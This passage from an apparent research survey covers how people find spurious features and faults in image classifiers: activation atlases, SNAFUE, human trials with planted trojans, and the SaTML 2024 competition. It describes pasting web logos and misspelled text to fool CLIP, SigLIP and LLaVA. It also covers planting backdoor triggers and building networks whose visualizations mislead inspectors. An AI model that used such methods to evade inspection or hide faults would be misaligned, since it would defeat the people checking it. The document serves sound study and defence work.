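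The distinction is useful, though Casper, Li and colleagues seem to have assigned the causes by judging what was plausible. Other causes are possible. For example, some photos of spatulas may show them next to a grill, in which case the parallel lines would be a fault of the data. Counting cats in the training photos of cartons and envelopes would be a better basis for deciding, as with the noodles. The terminology is also confusing. In Google's announcement of the atlases, Carter (2019) calls the baseball error a "shortcut", a word people often use for spurious correlations, but attributes the error to a resemblance.

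### Where the search fails

Casper and colleagues list five ways in which SNAFUE can fail to produce an informative attack, and more than one can apply at once:

- The collection doesn't contain a picture with the relevant feature.
- The collection contains one, but the search doesn't select it. When they planted faults in a network and added the four pictures that trigger them to the collection, only one of the four ranked among the top 300. The others ranked between 2,592nd and 36,106th.
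- The pictures resemble the target class, as with the African elephants.
- The pictures have no visible theme. This happened with damselflies and dragonflies.
- The pictures are alike in several ways at once. For two breeds of dog, the redbone and the vizsla, several of the pictures shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and any of these could have been responsible.

The ranks of the planted triggers are probably the most worrying result, because they show that SNAFUE can miss a serious fault even when its collection contains a perfect example. So a pair isn't necessarily safe just because SNAFUE finds nothing for it.

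The last two failures concern the person who has to interpret the pictures. Casper and colleagues tried to automate this step too, by captioning each picture with BLIP and asking ChatGPT 3.5 to summarize the captions. This worked for the cats and the children. For the red and orange cars, the summary mentioned vehicles but not their color, and for the parallel lines, it reported no clear theme. They concluded that a person was clearly better at this than BLIP and ChatGPT together. The captions probably caused much of the difficulty, because they tend to name objects and leave out colors and patterns. Models that can process all ten pictures together are now common and would avoid this problem.

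The description needs a separate test, no matter who writes it. SNAFUE chose the ten cat pictures because they worked, and they may have something else in common, such as a soft brown texture. One could paste randomly chosen pictures of cats into new photos of envelopes, and do the same with pictures of dogs as a control. If the random cats worked nearly as well as the chosen ones and the dogs worked much worse, "cat" would be a good description, because it would have led to a successful prediction, as in the atlas experiments.

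### Generated scenes and larger collections

Later methods replace the pasted picture with a complete scene, which avoids unnatural edges and covered objects. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) starts from what individual neurons contribute to CLIP's output. To make CLIP classify a cat as a dog, the method finds words that the neurons spuriously link to "dog", such as "elephant". A language model then writes scene descriptions that combine these words with "cat", and an image generator makes ten pictures from each description.

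*Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (Zhu, 2024) searches for text prompts that produce images that fool a classifier. A genetic algorithm varies the words in the prompts and keeps the ones that succeed, while CLIP checks that the images still match their intended meaning. Without this check, a generator can produce an animal that is half cat and half dog, and then it's unclear whether the classifier made a mistake. The attacks also worked on other classifiers and with other image generators, and some of the features that caused errors also did so in real photos.

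*DASH* (2025) uses generated images in the same way that SNAFUE uses synthetic patches, as queries for finding real ones. It looks for photos in which a vision-language model reports an object that isn't there. The queries are either images optimized to deceive the model or texts from a language model. The system then:

- retrieves similar photos from ReLAION-5B, a very large collection of images from the web
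- keeps those for which the model says that the object is present and a separate object detector says that it isn't
- retrieves further photos similar to these, to see whether the error recurs
- groups the photos that cause errors into clusters of similar scenes.

The further retrieval in *DASH* improves on SNAFUE because it tests whether an error extends to new photos of the same kind. *DASH* also filters images with a separate detector instead of the scores of the model under test, although the detector can make mistakes too. However, *DASH* covers objects that models wrongly report in ordinary photos, not pasted-in pictures.

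### Logos and misspelled words

The closest successor to SNAFUE is *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, by Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025). They collected about 87,000 graphics and pieces of text from a dataset of web images, leaving out text that exactly matched a class name. They pasted these at random places into just ten photos per class and ranked them by how often the model output the target class. For the most effective ones, they then chose the best position, which was usually at the top of the image.

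This is much closer to brute force than SNAFUE, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations. With so many candidates and so few photos, some would do well by luck, but Qraitem and colleagues measured the final success rates on separate photos. They also controlled for the effect of covering part of the image by hiding the same area with a blank mask and counting only the photos that the model still classified correctly. If 80 out of 100 photos pass this check and a logo changes the model's classification of 32 of those to the target class, the success rate is 40%. Neither SNAFUE nor the atlas test had such a strict control for each photo.

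The pasted items covered a small part of the image but succeeded up to 90% of the time, and combinations of text and graphics came close to 100% in some cases. Text worked best, followed by graphics with text, then graphics without text. Some examples are easy to understand, such as misspellings like "senors" supporting the class "senior", red and white designs supporting "Japan", and brown logos supporting "brown hair".

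These rates are not comparable with SNAFUE's because several of the tasks had only two or four possible answers. In a task with two answers, such as whether a person is smiling, any error counts as a success, whereas a pasted baseball has to make the classifier choose one particular label out of 1,000.

The attacks worked on CLIP, on SigLIP, and on LLaVA, which combines an image encoder with a language model. CLIP was the most vulnerable. Items that Qraitem and colleagues found with one model often worked on others, with success rates of up to 90%, though they worked less well on SigLIP. More careful filtering of the training data made little difference. This fits the view that the errors come from regularities in web images that all these models learned, but the models have much else in common that could also explain it, as with ResNet18 and InceptionV1. Describing the pasted items in the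 model's prompt lowered success rates by up to 15% and helped least against graphics without text.

### Agents that run the experiments

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that automates more of the reasoning. The agent can retrieve real images that a classifier scores highly, generate new images from text, and edit one aspect of an image while keeping the rest. After each experiment it receives the classifier's confidence scores and can use them to plan another. SNAFUE stops once it has found ten pictures that work as attacks, whereas an agent like this can go on to test why they work.

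None of these later studies appears to include the three atlas pairs, and nobody seems to have tried the original baseball, noodles or locomotive on the leading vision models of 2026. The tools for running such tests are much better than in 2019. An image-editing model could produce the controls that the atlas cases still lack, such as a baseball without stitching, and an agent could paste them into hundreds of photos and test several classifiers.

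## Do visualizations help people find faults? Planted triggers and human trials

Carter and colleagues noticed the noodles and the baseball in their atlases, but nobody knows how many similar faults they overlooked. Counting missed faults requires a network whose faults the experimenters already know. Casper, Li and colleagues made one by planting trojans in a ResNet50 classifier. A trojan is a deliberate fault that makes a chosen trigger, such as a smiley face, produce a chosen wrong label. They showed people pictures generated from the network and asked them to identify the triggers.

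These studies tested feature visualization, which supplies the pictures in an activation atlas, but they didn't test atlases themselves. Their results are the closest available evidence on whether an atlas would reveal a fault nobody suspects.

### Twelve planted triggers

The network had 12 trojans, four of each type:

| Type | Trigger | Example | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photo | Smiley emoji → "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
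| Style | The whole photo redrawn in the style of another image | Elephant skin → "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is really in the photo | Fork → "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans work on any photo, and the other half work only on photos of one class. For example, adding a strawberry to a photo of a red wolf makes the network label it "goose". To keep the strawberry from affecting other classes in this way, Casper, Li and colleagues also added strawberries to training photos of those classes without changing the labels.

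The natural-feature trojans are the most similar to the noodle error. To plant the fork, the researchers relabeled about 850 training photos that already contained a fork, or about 1 in 1,500 of the full set, as "cicada". The class also had roughly 1,300 real photos of cicadas, so forks appeared in around 40% of it. The 31% success rate is lower than the 45% for pasted noodles, but the noodles only had to change the prediction from one class to a similar one.

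### What people recognized

Casper, Li and colleagues compared nine methods, seven from earlier work and two new ones, including SNAFUE. For each trojan, each method produced ten pictures aimed at the target class. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods. Participants chose each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

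Four of the existing methods were versions of feature visualization. Each visualized either the output for the target class or ten neurons that strongly affect this output. To optimize the image, the Fourier version, from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, adjusts a mixture of wave patterns, while the CPPN version adjusts a small network that generates the image.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization, Fourier (class output or neurons) | No compelling evidence of success |
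| Feature visualization, CPPN, class output | Among the best |
| Feature visualization, CPPN, neurons | Worse than drawing the class output |
| TABOR, a tool for reconstructing triggers | No compelling evidence of success |
| Adversarial patches | In between |
| Patches from an image generator (two versions) | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Among the best |

The best single method led people to the right answer 49% of the time. Assuming people guessed at random when they didn't recognize a trigger, they recognized it about 42% of the time. Showing them the pictures from all nine methods together worked better than any single method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. No method revealed the style trojans.

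The Fourier version failed and the CPPN version was among the best, although both had the same network and the same target, so the difference must come from how each version generates images. A feature missing from a visualization may therefore still matter to the network, which is another reason not to treat a normal-looking atlas as a sign of safety.

Casper, Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why visualizing individual neurons worked poorly. A trigger usually acts through a combination of neurons, and many of the neurons also respond to things unrelated to it. The first problem should be smaller for an atlas, because it shows combinations of neurons. The second is probably worse, because an atlas contains hundreds or thousands of pictures instead of ten.

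The survey was easier than a real search in some ways, because the pictures already concerned the faulty class and the right answer was on a list. The researchers add that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations. But the participants couldn't test their guesses, whereas Carter and colleagues could test theirs by pasting a baseball into an image.

### Triggers that are missing from the photos

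Casper, Li and colleagues argue that a method tied to a dataset can't reveal a trojan unless the dataset contains the trigger. Such a method can only show how the network responds to features the user already has examples of, and the user could often learn as much by checking directly how the network handles those examples. They think this partly explains why interpretability tools have revealed so few previously unknown faults.

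This applies to the atlas, which depends on a sample of photos. Suppose someone downloads the network with the smiley trojan and makes an atlas from ordinary ImageNet photos. Hardly any of them contain the emoji, so the atlas for "bullfrog" will look normal.

Having the altered training set would help. One in 3,000 of its images contains the emoji, which covers about 8% of the image. A sample of one vector from each of a million images would therefore include about 27 vectors from the emoji. These would be too few to see in the full atlas, but they could be visible in a class activation atlas for "bullfrog", which might contain about 1,000 vectors.

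The argument is much weaker for the fork. Ordinary photos contain forks, and the faulty network should treat them as evidence for "cicada" even in correctly labeled photos. A class activation atlas made from clean photos should therefore show the forks, and the same goes for the baseball. Accidental correlations also come from the training photos, so the relevant features must be in those photos. For other features, one can sample different photos, as Carter and colleagues suggest, but this requires some idea of what might be missing.

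An atlas might even reveal some style trojans. ImageNet has many photos of elephants, and if their skin triggers the planted fault, elephant skin should appear in the atlas for "ice cream". Nobody seems to have tried this. A good test would be to give people atlases of the faulty network without telling them which classes to examine, and compare the faults they find with those found by people who browse only photos.

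Having the trigger in the data doesn't guarantee that a tool will find it. Casper, Li and colleagues gave 16 attribution methods images that contained patch triggers, and checked whether the methods highlighted the triggers. Only occlusion, which covers part of an image and measures the change in the output, consistently beat a simple edge detector. Five others did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Multiplying each input pixel by its gradient was not among them. Atlases use the same calculation on a layer's activations, where it may work better than on pixels, as Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues believed, but this test doesn't provide evidence for that.

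### A competition to find the triggers

The benchmark led to a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes its two challenges. One was to beat the 49% record on the original 12 trojans with a new method. The other was to identify, by any means, four more natural-feature trojans, whose triggers the organizers had kept secret.

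Yun's team set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, which trains an image generator to produce patches that fool the network, and also identified all four secret triggers. Nicolson's *TextCAVs* (2024), which took third place, identified all four as well. TextCAVs converts a word into a direction in the classifier's activations, then multiplies this direction by the gradient of a class logit. This is the atlas's attribution formula with a word's vector in place of a photo's, so a user can test "spoon" without a photo of one.

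| Entry | Spoon → "lawn mower" | Carrot → "drum" | Chair → "coho salmon" | Potted plant → "punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| TextCAVs | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Prototype Generation | Correct | Correct | Correct | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
| SNAFUE | Correct | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

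Some of the wrong answers may reflect real properties of the network. Boxing gloves probably often appear with punching bags, and barrels look like drums. Someone looking for ordinary spurious correlations would want to find the gloves, but here they counted as a miss.

Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualization by Tagade and Rumbelow, achieved a nearly perfect result. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximizing the class logit tended to hide trojans behind stronger natural features. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, which Carter and colleagues had also used in theirs, but strong natural features were still visible in the results.

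The two methods with perfect scores could both compare the faulty network with an ordinary one, an advantage rarely available for natural faults. With noodles and woks, the ordinary network probably has the same fault, because it learned from the same photos. The competition is therefore good evidence that people can find planted objects, though style trojans remained undiscovered. It is weaker evidence that people can find accidental correlations.

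### Synthetic pictures and example photos

Researchers can also evaluate feature visualization by testing whether it helps people predict what a network responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this for InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a feature map (one neuron's activations across all positions), then chose which of two new photos would also activate it strongly.

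In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photos that strongly activate the feature map. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 participants gave similar results, and people familiar with neural networks did no better than others. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photo. The single-image condition is the closest to an atlas, which has one image per cell, though the neighboring cells provide some context.

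The task favors photos, however. The correct answer is one of the photos that most strongly activate the feature map, so it probably shares incidental content with the reference photos. As with the dogs on sofas in Karpathy's map, a participant can match the photos without knowing which part of them the network responds to.

Tests of this kind can also overstate how much people understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated a later version of the task but replaced the strongly activating reference photos with photos from the middle of the ranking, which contain little information about the feature. Participants should have been right half of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The trials also included photos that activate the feature least, so participants could choose by elimination.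 Borowski and colleagues' comparison with a single reference image left those photos out, so it is more trustworthy in this respect than their headline figures.

### Predicting what happens when part of a photo disappears

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested more directly whether synthetic pictures isolate what causes an activation. They covered a square in two different places of the same photo and asked which version would still activate a unit of InceptionV1 more. They recruited 323 crowdworkers and analyzed 50 in each of five conditions. The results were:

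| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Photos, blurred photos, or photos mixed with synthetic pictures | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Simply choosing the version in which the main object is more visible, without any reference images, was right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers did the task as experts and were only 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers.

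Synthetic pictures had no advantage over photos here, and only a small one over no reference images. This is fairly strong evidence, at least for single units, against the usual argument that synthetic pictures are better at isolating causes. But the square covered about 16% of the photo, so it often hid several features at once and would be a poor way to tell whether a network responds to noodles or to the dish under them.

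### Better pictures

The drawing method was part of the problem. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the Fourier method fills visualizations of newer networks with fine, unnatural patterns. A Fourier representation describes an image as a set of waves, each with a magnitude, or strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks are. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at their averages for natural photos and optimizes only the phases.

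They repeated the task with covered squares on the class outputs of three networks, using data from 174 participants. People did significantly better with MACO than with the Fourier method, which wasn't significantly better than showing no pictures. So the weak results for the older pictures don't mean that synthetic pictures can't help.

But more natural pictures aren't necessarily better for finding faults. Fel and colleagues caution that a picture may have to depart from the statistics of natural photos to show a spurious feature. They also found that removing the random crops and noise that MACO applies during optimization raised the class logit from about 5 to about 12 but made the pictures less natural.

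*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further toward realism. It generates an image whose activations match the distribution of those from real reference photos, typically 50 from the class, rather than maximizing an activation. For neurons inside the network, it also weights each activation by its relevance to that neuron, to keep out backgrounds that merely accompany the feature.

In a trial with nine neurons from inside a ResNet50, 42 participants chose correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. The high score for the Fourier method suggests that these questions were much easier than those in the 2021 trial. VITAL also did best in another study, in which 58 people rated how well pictures matched a word or a set of photos, and described other pictures in their own words.

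A picture scores well on these tests if it looks like its class. A clean, empty wok would score well, but someone looking for faults needs to see the noodles. VITAL might well include them, since many of the reference photos may contain noodles. But VITAL normally doesn't use the relevance weights for class outputs, so the noodles could appear even if the network ignored them.

Görgün and colleagues' experiments show how much the pictures depend on the reference photos. When they added 20 photos from outside the class, the share of pictures that CLIP recognized as the right class fell from 67% to 47%. The ResNet50 itself hadn't changed, and it still classified 99.9% of the pictures correctly. This dependence also brings back the problem of missing triggers, because clean photos of bullfrogs would steer VITAL away from drawing a smiley face.

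### Networks that produce misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that behave normally on photos but produce false visualizations. In one, they added a small classifier that distinguishes photos from the synthetic images that arise during optimization. A modified output for "feather" then works as follows:

- If the input is a photo, it passes on the score for feathers.
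- If the input is synthetic, it passes on the score for donuts.

Feature visualization of this output produces an image of a donut, although the network still recognizes feathers. Geirhos and colleagues altered the whole last layer of InceptionV1 in the same way, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

A second method doesn't need the extra classifier. Feature visualization drives activations much higher than photos do, so one can add units that are inactive on photos but control the image produced during optimization. With this method, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produced nearly identical images, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

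In an atlas of that layer, only the pictures would be misleading. The activations for photos are the same as before, so the layout, averages and class labels would not change. Showing a few of the original photo patches for each cell would be a simple precaution, although Geirhos and colleagues note that people can manipulate example photos too.

Few people would sabotage a network in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They made a picture for each class and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photos. In the first two-thirds of the layers, a picture of a class was about as similar to photos of that class as photos of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. They conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes photos.

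They also proved a limit on how well such pictures can predict a neuron's response to other images. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and we know exactly which images produce the minimum and maximum. Guessing 0.5 for every other image gives an error of at most 0.5. Without strong assumptions about the neuron, no way of interpreting the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error. Two neurons could share the same extremes but respond very differently to an ordinary photo of a dog.

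This worst-case result is compatible with pictures being useful on average, as they were for Borowski and colleagues' participants. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. Carter and colleagues worked this way, using real photos to test what the atlas suggested.

People's confidence that they understand a picture can't replace such a test. In their main study, Colin and colleagues analyzed responses from 377 people about features of six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic MACO picture, nine photos and heatmaps, so the study can't isolate the effect of the synthetic pictures. One group clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photo, and another described the feature. People were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, a widely used model, but those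 descriptions agreed with each other the least. DINOv2 also had the lowest score for clicking in the right place.

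## Finding spurious features for every ImageNet class

Nobody can examine an atlas plot for every pair of ImageNet classes. Other methods have a computer propose a few suspect features for each class, so people only need to accept or reject them. The fireboat and the wok appear in the resulting lists.

### Clustering heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* takes its name from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions. Its method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), starts from heatmaps that show how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's output. To make a heatmap, one divides the output score among the neurons of the previous layer, then among those of the layer before, and so on down to the pixels:

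$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is neuron $j$'s share of the score, and $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$'s activation. If neuron $j$ has a share of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The shares of all the pixels add up to the original score.

SpRAy then works as follows:

- Compute a heatmap for every photo of a class, and shrink them all to the same small size.
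- Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, an algorithm that uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities.
- Look for large gaps between successive eigenvalues, which indicate well-separated groups.
- Show these groups to a person.

The researchers applied this to PASCAL VOC, a photo collection with 20 classes, and to the older classifier that also recognized boats by the water below them. Its heatmaps for "horse" formed four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other signs of horseback riding. The other two highlighted a source tag, a small piece of text near the edge of the photo, in portrait and landscape photos. About a fifth of the horse photos have such a tag.

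Removing the tag from horse photos greatly weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse", and adding the tag to a photo of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". Like the baseball test, this is convincing evidence of a fault.

SpRAy also revealed that a neural network had learned to recognize airplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the photos. The researchers had added the padding because the network needed square inputs. They had earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

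A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is, which is enough to find a tag that is always in the same corner. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) argue that SpRAy needs a lot of human supervision and may miss features without a consistent shape and position. Noodles would probably be a hard case because they lie inside the wok, so the heatmaps for full and empty woks might both highlight the middle of the photo. An atlas, by contrast, can show noodles but not where they were in the photo.

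### Labeling five neurons per class

Salient ImageNet starts from neurons instead of heatmaps. Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs, because neurons in the last layer of such robust networks often correspond to recognizable features. For each class, they multiplied each neuron's average activation by its weight for the class and kept the five neurons with the highest products.

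Five crowd workers then judged each neuron. They saw the five photos that activated the neuron most, chosen from those the network assigned to the class, along with heatmaps of the relevant regions and versions of the photos altered to activate the neuron even more. The feature counted as spurious if at least three workers placed it in a separate object or the background, and otherwise as core, meaning part of the object. An earlier version of the task defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label, and under that definition workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious.

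Of the 1,160 features examined across 232 classes, 160 were spurious, spread over 93 classes. All five features for "space bar" were spurious, presumably because photos of a space bar usually show the rest of the keyboard.

This list has two spurious features for "wok". Noise in the relevant regions lowered accuracy by 46 points for the first and 38 points for the second. The neuron behind the first is also listed for "soup bowl", with the same drop of 46 points. It probably detects food, which accompanies both woks and soup bowls without being part of either, though not necessarily noodles.

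These drops overstate the role of some backgrounds, because noise over a lake changes more of a photo than noise over a duck's head. Singla and Feizi therefore also compared features after strengthening the noise on the object until the total amount was similar. They report similar trends, but the results vary considerably between classes:

| Class | Drop with noise on an object feature | Drop with noise on a spurious feature |
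|---|---|---|
| Drake | 17 points | 42 points |
| Lycaenid (a butterfly) | 17 points | 43 points |
| Coucal (a bird) | 42 points | 28 points |
| Jacamar (a bird) | 38 points | 22 points |

In eight of the first 12 classes shown, noise on the spurious feature still did more damage than noise on the object, while in the other four it did the same or less.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labeling to all 1,000 classes. It found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five features were spurious. The University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* website lets people explore the features and offers 6.4 million masks marking where they occur.

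To check whether a neuron highlights the same thing across photos, workers compared its heatmaps for the 260 photos of the class that activated it most. The heatmaps were consistent for 96% of the core features and 87% of the spurious ones, so about one in eight spurious features may not refer to any single thing.

One neuron, which probably detects mountains, was spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "mountains", "valley" and "volcano". The classifier uses it for several classes for a different reason than it does the baseball detector. The neuron seems to detect mountains correctly, and the fault is in the weights that connect it to the animal and ski classes.

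### Splitting a class's evidence into components

*Spurious Features Everywhere* looks for combinations of neurons. For class $k$, it multiplies each number $\phi_j(x)$ in the last layer by its weight $w_{kj}$, which gives the contribution of neuron $j$ to the logit. Principal component analysis then finds the directions $v_l$ in which these contributions vary most among the training photos of the class. If $\psi(x)$ is the list of contributions for photo $x$ and $\bar\psi$ is the average over the class, component $l$ adds

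$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\langle \psi(x) - \bar\psi,\ v_l\rangle$$

to the logit. These scores and a constant add up to the logit exactly. Here is an invented example with two neurons that support "fireboat":

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over photos of fireboats | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Photo with a large water jet | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Difference | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

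If one component has the direction (0.8, 0.6), the difference is exactly 2.5 times that direction. The direction's entries sum to 1.4, so the component's score is 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5. The component accounts for all the extra evidence in this photo, even though neither neuron responds only to water jets.

The components are orthogonal, which makes them less repetitive than a list of important neurons. When the researchers applied both methods to Singla and Feizi's network, three of the top five neurons for "badger" responded most strongly to the same five photos. For "groom", the workers had labeled three neurons as spurious and one as core, although all four responded to much the same thing. Some of these labels came from 3-to-2 votes, so the labels for borderline features depend partly on chance.

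For each class, the researchers took the 128 components with the most variance and made a synthetic picture for each, starting from plain gray. They kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. A machine learning researcher then marked a component as spurious if the synthetic picture, five training photos and their heatmaps all pointed to something other than the object. This review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person removed the doubtful cases, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

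Crowd labeling took much longer. Singla and Feizi paid 10 cents per task, for an average of $8 an hour, which implies 45 seconds per answer. At that rate, collecting five answers for each of 1,160 features would take about 73 hours, and doing the same for all 1,000 classes would take over 300 hours. Most of the difference comes from having five people judge each feature separately, and some comes from showing an expert ten components at once.

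### Photos that lack the object

*Spurious Features Everywhere* calls a spurious feature harmful only if it makes the classifier predict the class even when the object is absent. To test this, the researchers ranked 9 million photos from another collection, OpenImages, by the score of a spurious component and looked for photos without the object. Using existing photos avoids both noise and the artificial edges of a pasted picture. As with the bird feeders labeled "hummingbird", four classifiers all made the same mistake on dozens of these photos. Graffiti alone was enough to make them predict "freight car".

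For "fireboat", the feature was a water jet, which Salient ImageNet had also found. Water jets appear more often in training photos of fireboats than of fountains, and the classifiers labeled many photos of fountains "fireboat". When the researchers used an image generator to add water jets to a photo, the robust network's label changed to "fireboat".

This is much stronger evidence of a fault than the atlas gave. Carter and colleagues compared fireboats with streetcars, and water seemed a sensible way to tell those two apart. But fountains also spray water, so it can't reliably distinguish them from fireboats. Whether a feature misleads a classifier depends heavily on which other classes share it, and an atlas user who compares only one pair can easily miss this.

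The researchers collected 75 photos for each of 100 spurious features in a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. They scored a classifier by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random photo of the real object a higher probability for the class than a random photo with only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier scores 1. For "flagpole", their robust network scored 0.279, so it usually gave photos of flags without a pole a higher "flagpole" probability than photos of actual flagpoles.

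A classifier can have a high AUC for a class and still make frequent errors. One had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but assigned more than 70% of the photos of handwriting without a quill to that class. The researchers kept only photos that at least two of four classifiers got wrong, so the error rate on these photos is not an estimate of how often such errors occur in practice. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) show that biases in the size and position of objects in a dataset can also affect how much a model relies on spurious features in the background. A classifier might need the water jet to recognize a small fireboat in a corner, but not one that fills the frame.

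### What a list of classes can miss

The methods differ from the atlas mainly in how many classes they cover and how they show harm:

| Method | Coverage | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Activation atlases | Three class pairs with large tests | Natural pictures pasted into photos |
| SpRAy | 20 classes | Source tag removed and inserted |
| Singla and colleagues | 1,000 classes, 630 spurious features | Noise added to parts of a photo |
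| *Spurious Features Everywhere* | 1,000 classes, 322 spurious features | Real photos without the object |

By these standards the atlas does poorly. Its one important advantage is that it can reveal when a feature the network uses to recognize one class also responds to something outside that class, such as the stitching on a baseball. Salient ImageNet takes the photos that the network labels "great white shark" and shows workers the ones that activate a neuron most. If the neuron responds to both teeth and stitching, nearly all of these photos will show sharks' mouths, and the workers will correctly say that the feature is part of the shark. Neural PCA has the same limitation, because it analyzes only the variation among training photos of sharks.

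A class activation atlas draws on photos of every class, so it can include a vector from a photo of a baseball game. The class-by-class methods are good at finding faults that come from a class's own photos, such as those involving water jets and noodles, but they are likely to miss confusions between things that never appear together.

Neural PCA could partly overcome this with the OpenImages search, which ranks photos of any subject. When the researchers searched with the bird feeder component for "hummingbird", many of the results showed red flowers. Hummingbird feeders often have parts that imitate flowers, so the search found a resemblance as well as a correlation. Ranking the same photos by components that people had labeled as core would be a simple way to look for resemblances like the baseball's.

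### Maps of neurons and of reasons

Bykov and colleagues adapted the activation atlas into a representation atlas, a map in which each point is a neuron. Their method compares neurons by how they respond to the images that activate them most. Watermarks and similar artifacts have little in common with the objects a network is supposed to recognize, so a neuron that detects them should be far from most others. People then inspect the outliers.

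The method can use synthetic images instead of photos, which helps someone who has a network but not its training data. Synthetic images could also, in principle, reveal a trigger that is missing from ordinary photos. However, using them makes the method depend on feature visualization, which failed to reveal many of the planted triggers in the tests with people.

The assumption about outliers also limits what the method can find. It could well find a detector for Chinese watermarks, which occur in ImageNet. But a detector for noodles would probably sit among those for other food, and one for water jets among those for fountains and geysers. These neurons are ordinary except that the network uses them as evidence for the wrong class.

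Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, mapped the reasons for a single neuron's response. Their feature attribution atlas uses the same products of activation and gradient as the original atlas but doesn't add them up. Each photo is represented by the full list of products, so UMAP places photos together if the same earlier neurons raised or lowered that neuron's activation. Features that have no effect on the neuron don't affect the placement, because their products are zero.

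To build a map, Hamblin and colleagues ran 100,000 ImageNet photos through InceptionV1, kept the 10,000 with the largest attributions, and averaged the lists within each cell of a grid. The border of each picture shows how strongly that picture activates the target. The researchers wanted to study inhibition and did not look for spurious features, but a map like this for the "fireboat" logit would show evidence against the class, which Carter and colleagues' filtered maps left out, as well as evidence for it.

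They also made a measurement that was missing in 2019, comparing the sum of the attributions at each layer with the actual logit for 20 random classes and several networks. The correlation was close to perfect at most layers and became poor only near the pixels. This supports using attribution in the middle of a network. It doesn't show that the sum is divided correctly among the features, or even that the sum equals the logit, since a sum that was always twice the logit would also correlate perfectly.

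SemanticLens (2025) makes a network searchable by text. It describes each neuron by the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate it most, and CLIP can compare these embeddings with a phrase. A user could type "noodles", get a ranked list of neurons, and check their weights for "wok". This is much faster than browsing a map. But a user who doesn't suspect baseballs won't search for them, so it would also help to list the neurons that support "great white shark" but match none of the words one would expect for that class.

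In *ChannelExplorer*, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen criticize activation atlases and similar maps because averages can't show individual images for debugging. Their tool shows each photo as a point, which helps users find mislabeled ones. Correcting the training data requires knowing which photos are causing the problem.

### Repairing the classifier

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi used their masks to train a new ResNet-50. In randomly chosen batches, they added noise everywhere except on the object. They also penalized the network if small changes outside the object had a large effect on its training loss. These are the averages over four runs:

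| Test | Ordinary training | With both methods |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Noise outside the object | 52.0% | 63.9% |
| Noise on the object | 12.1% | 9.0% |

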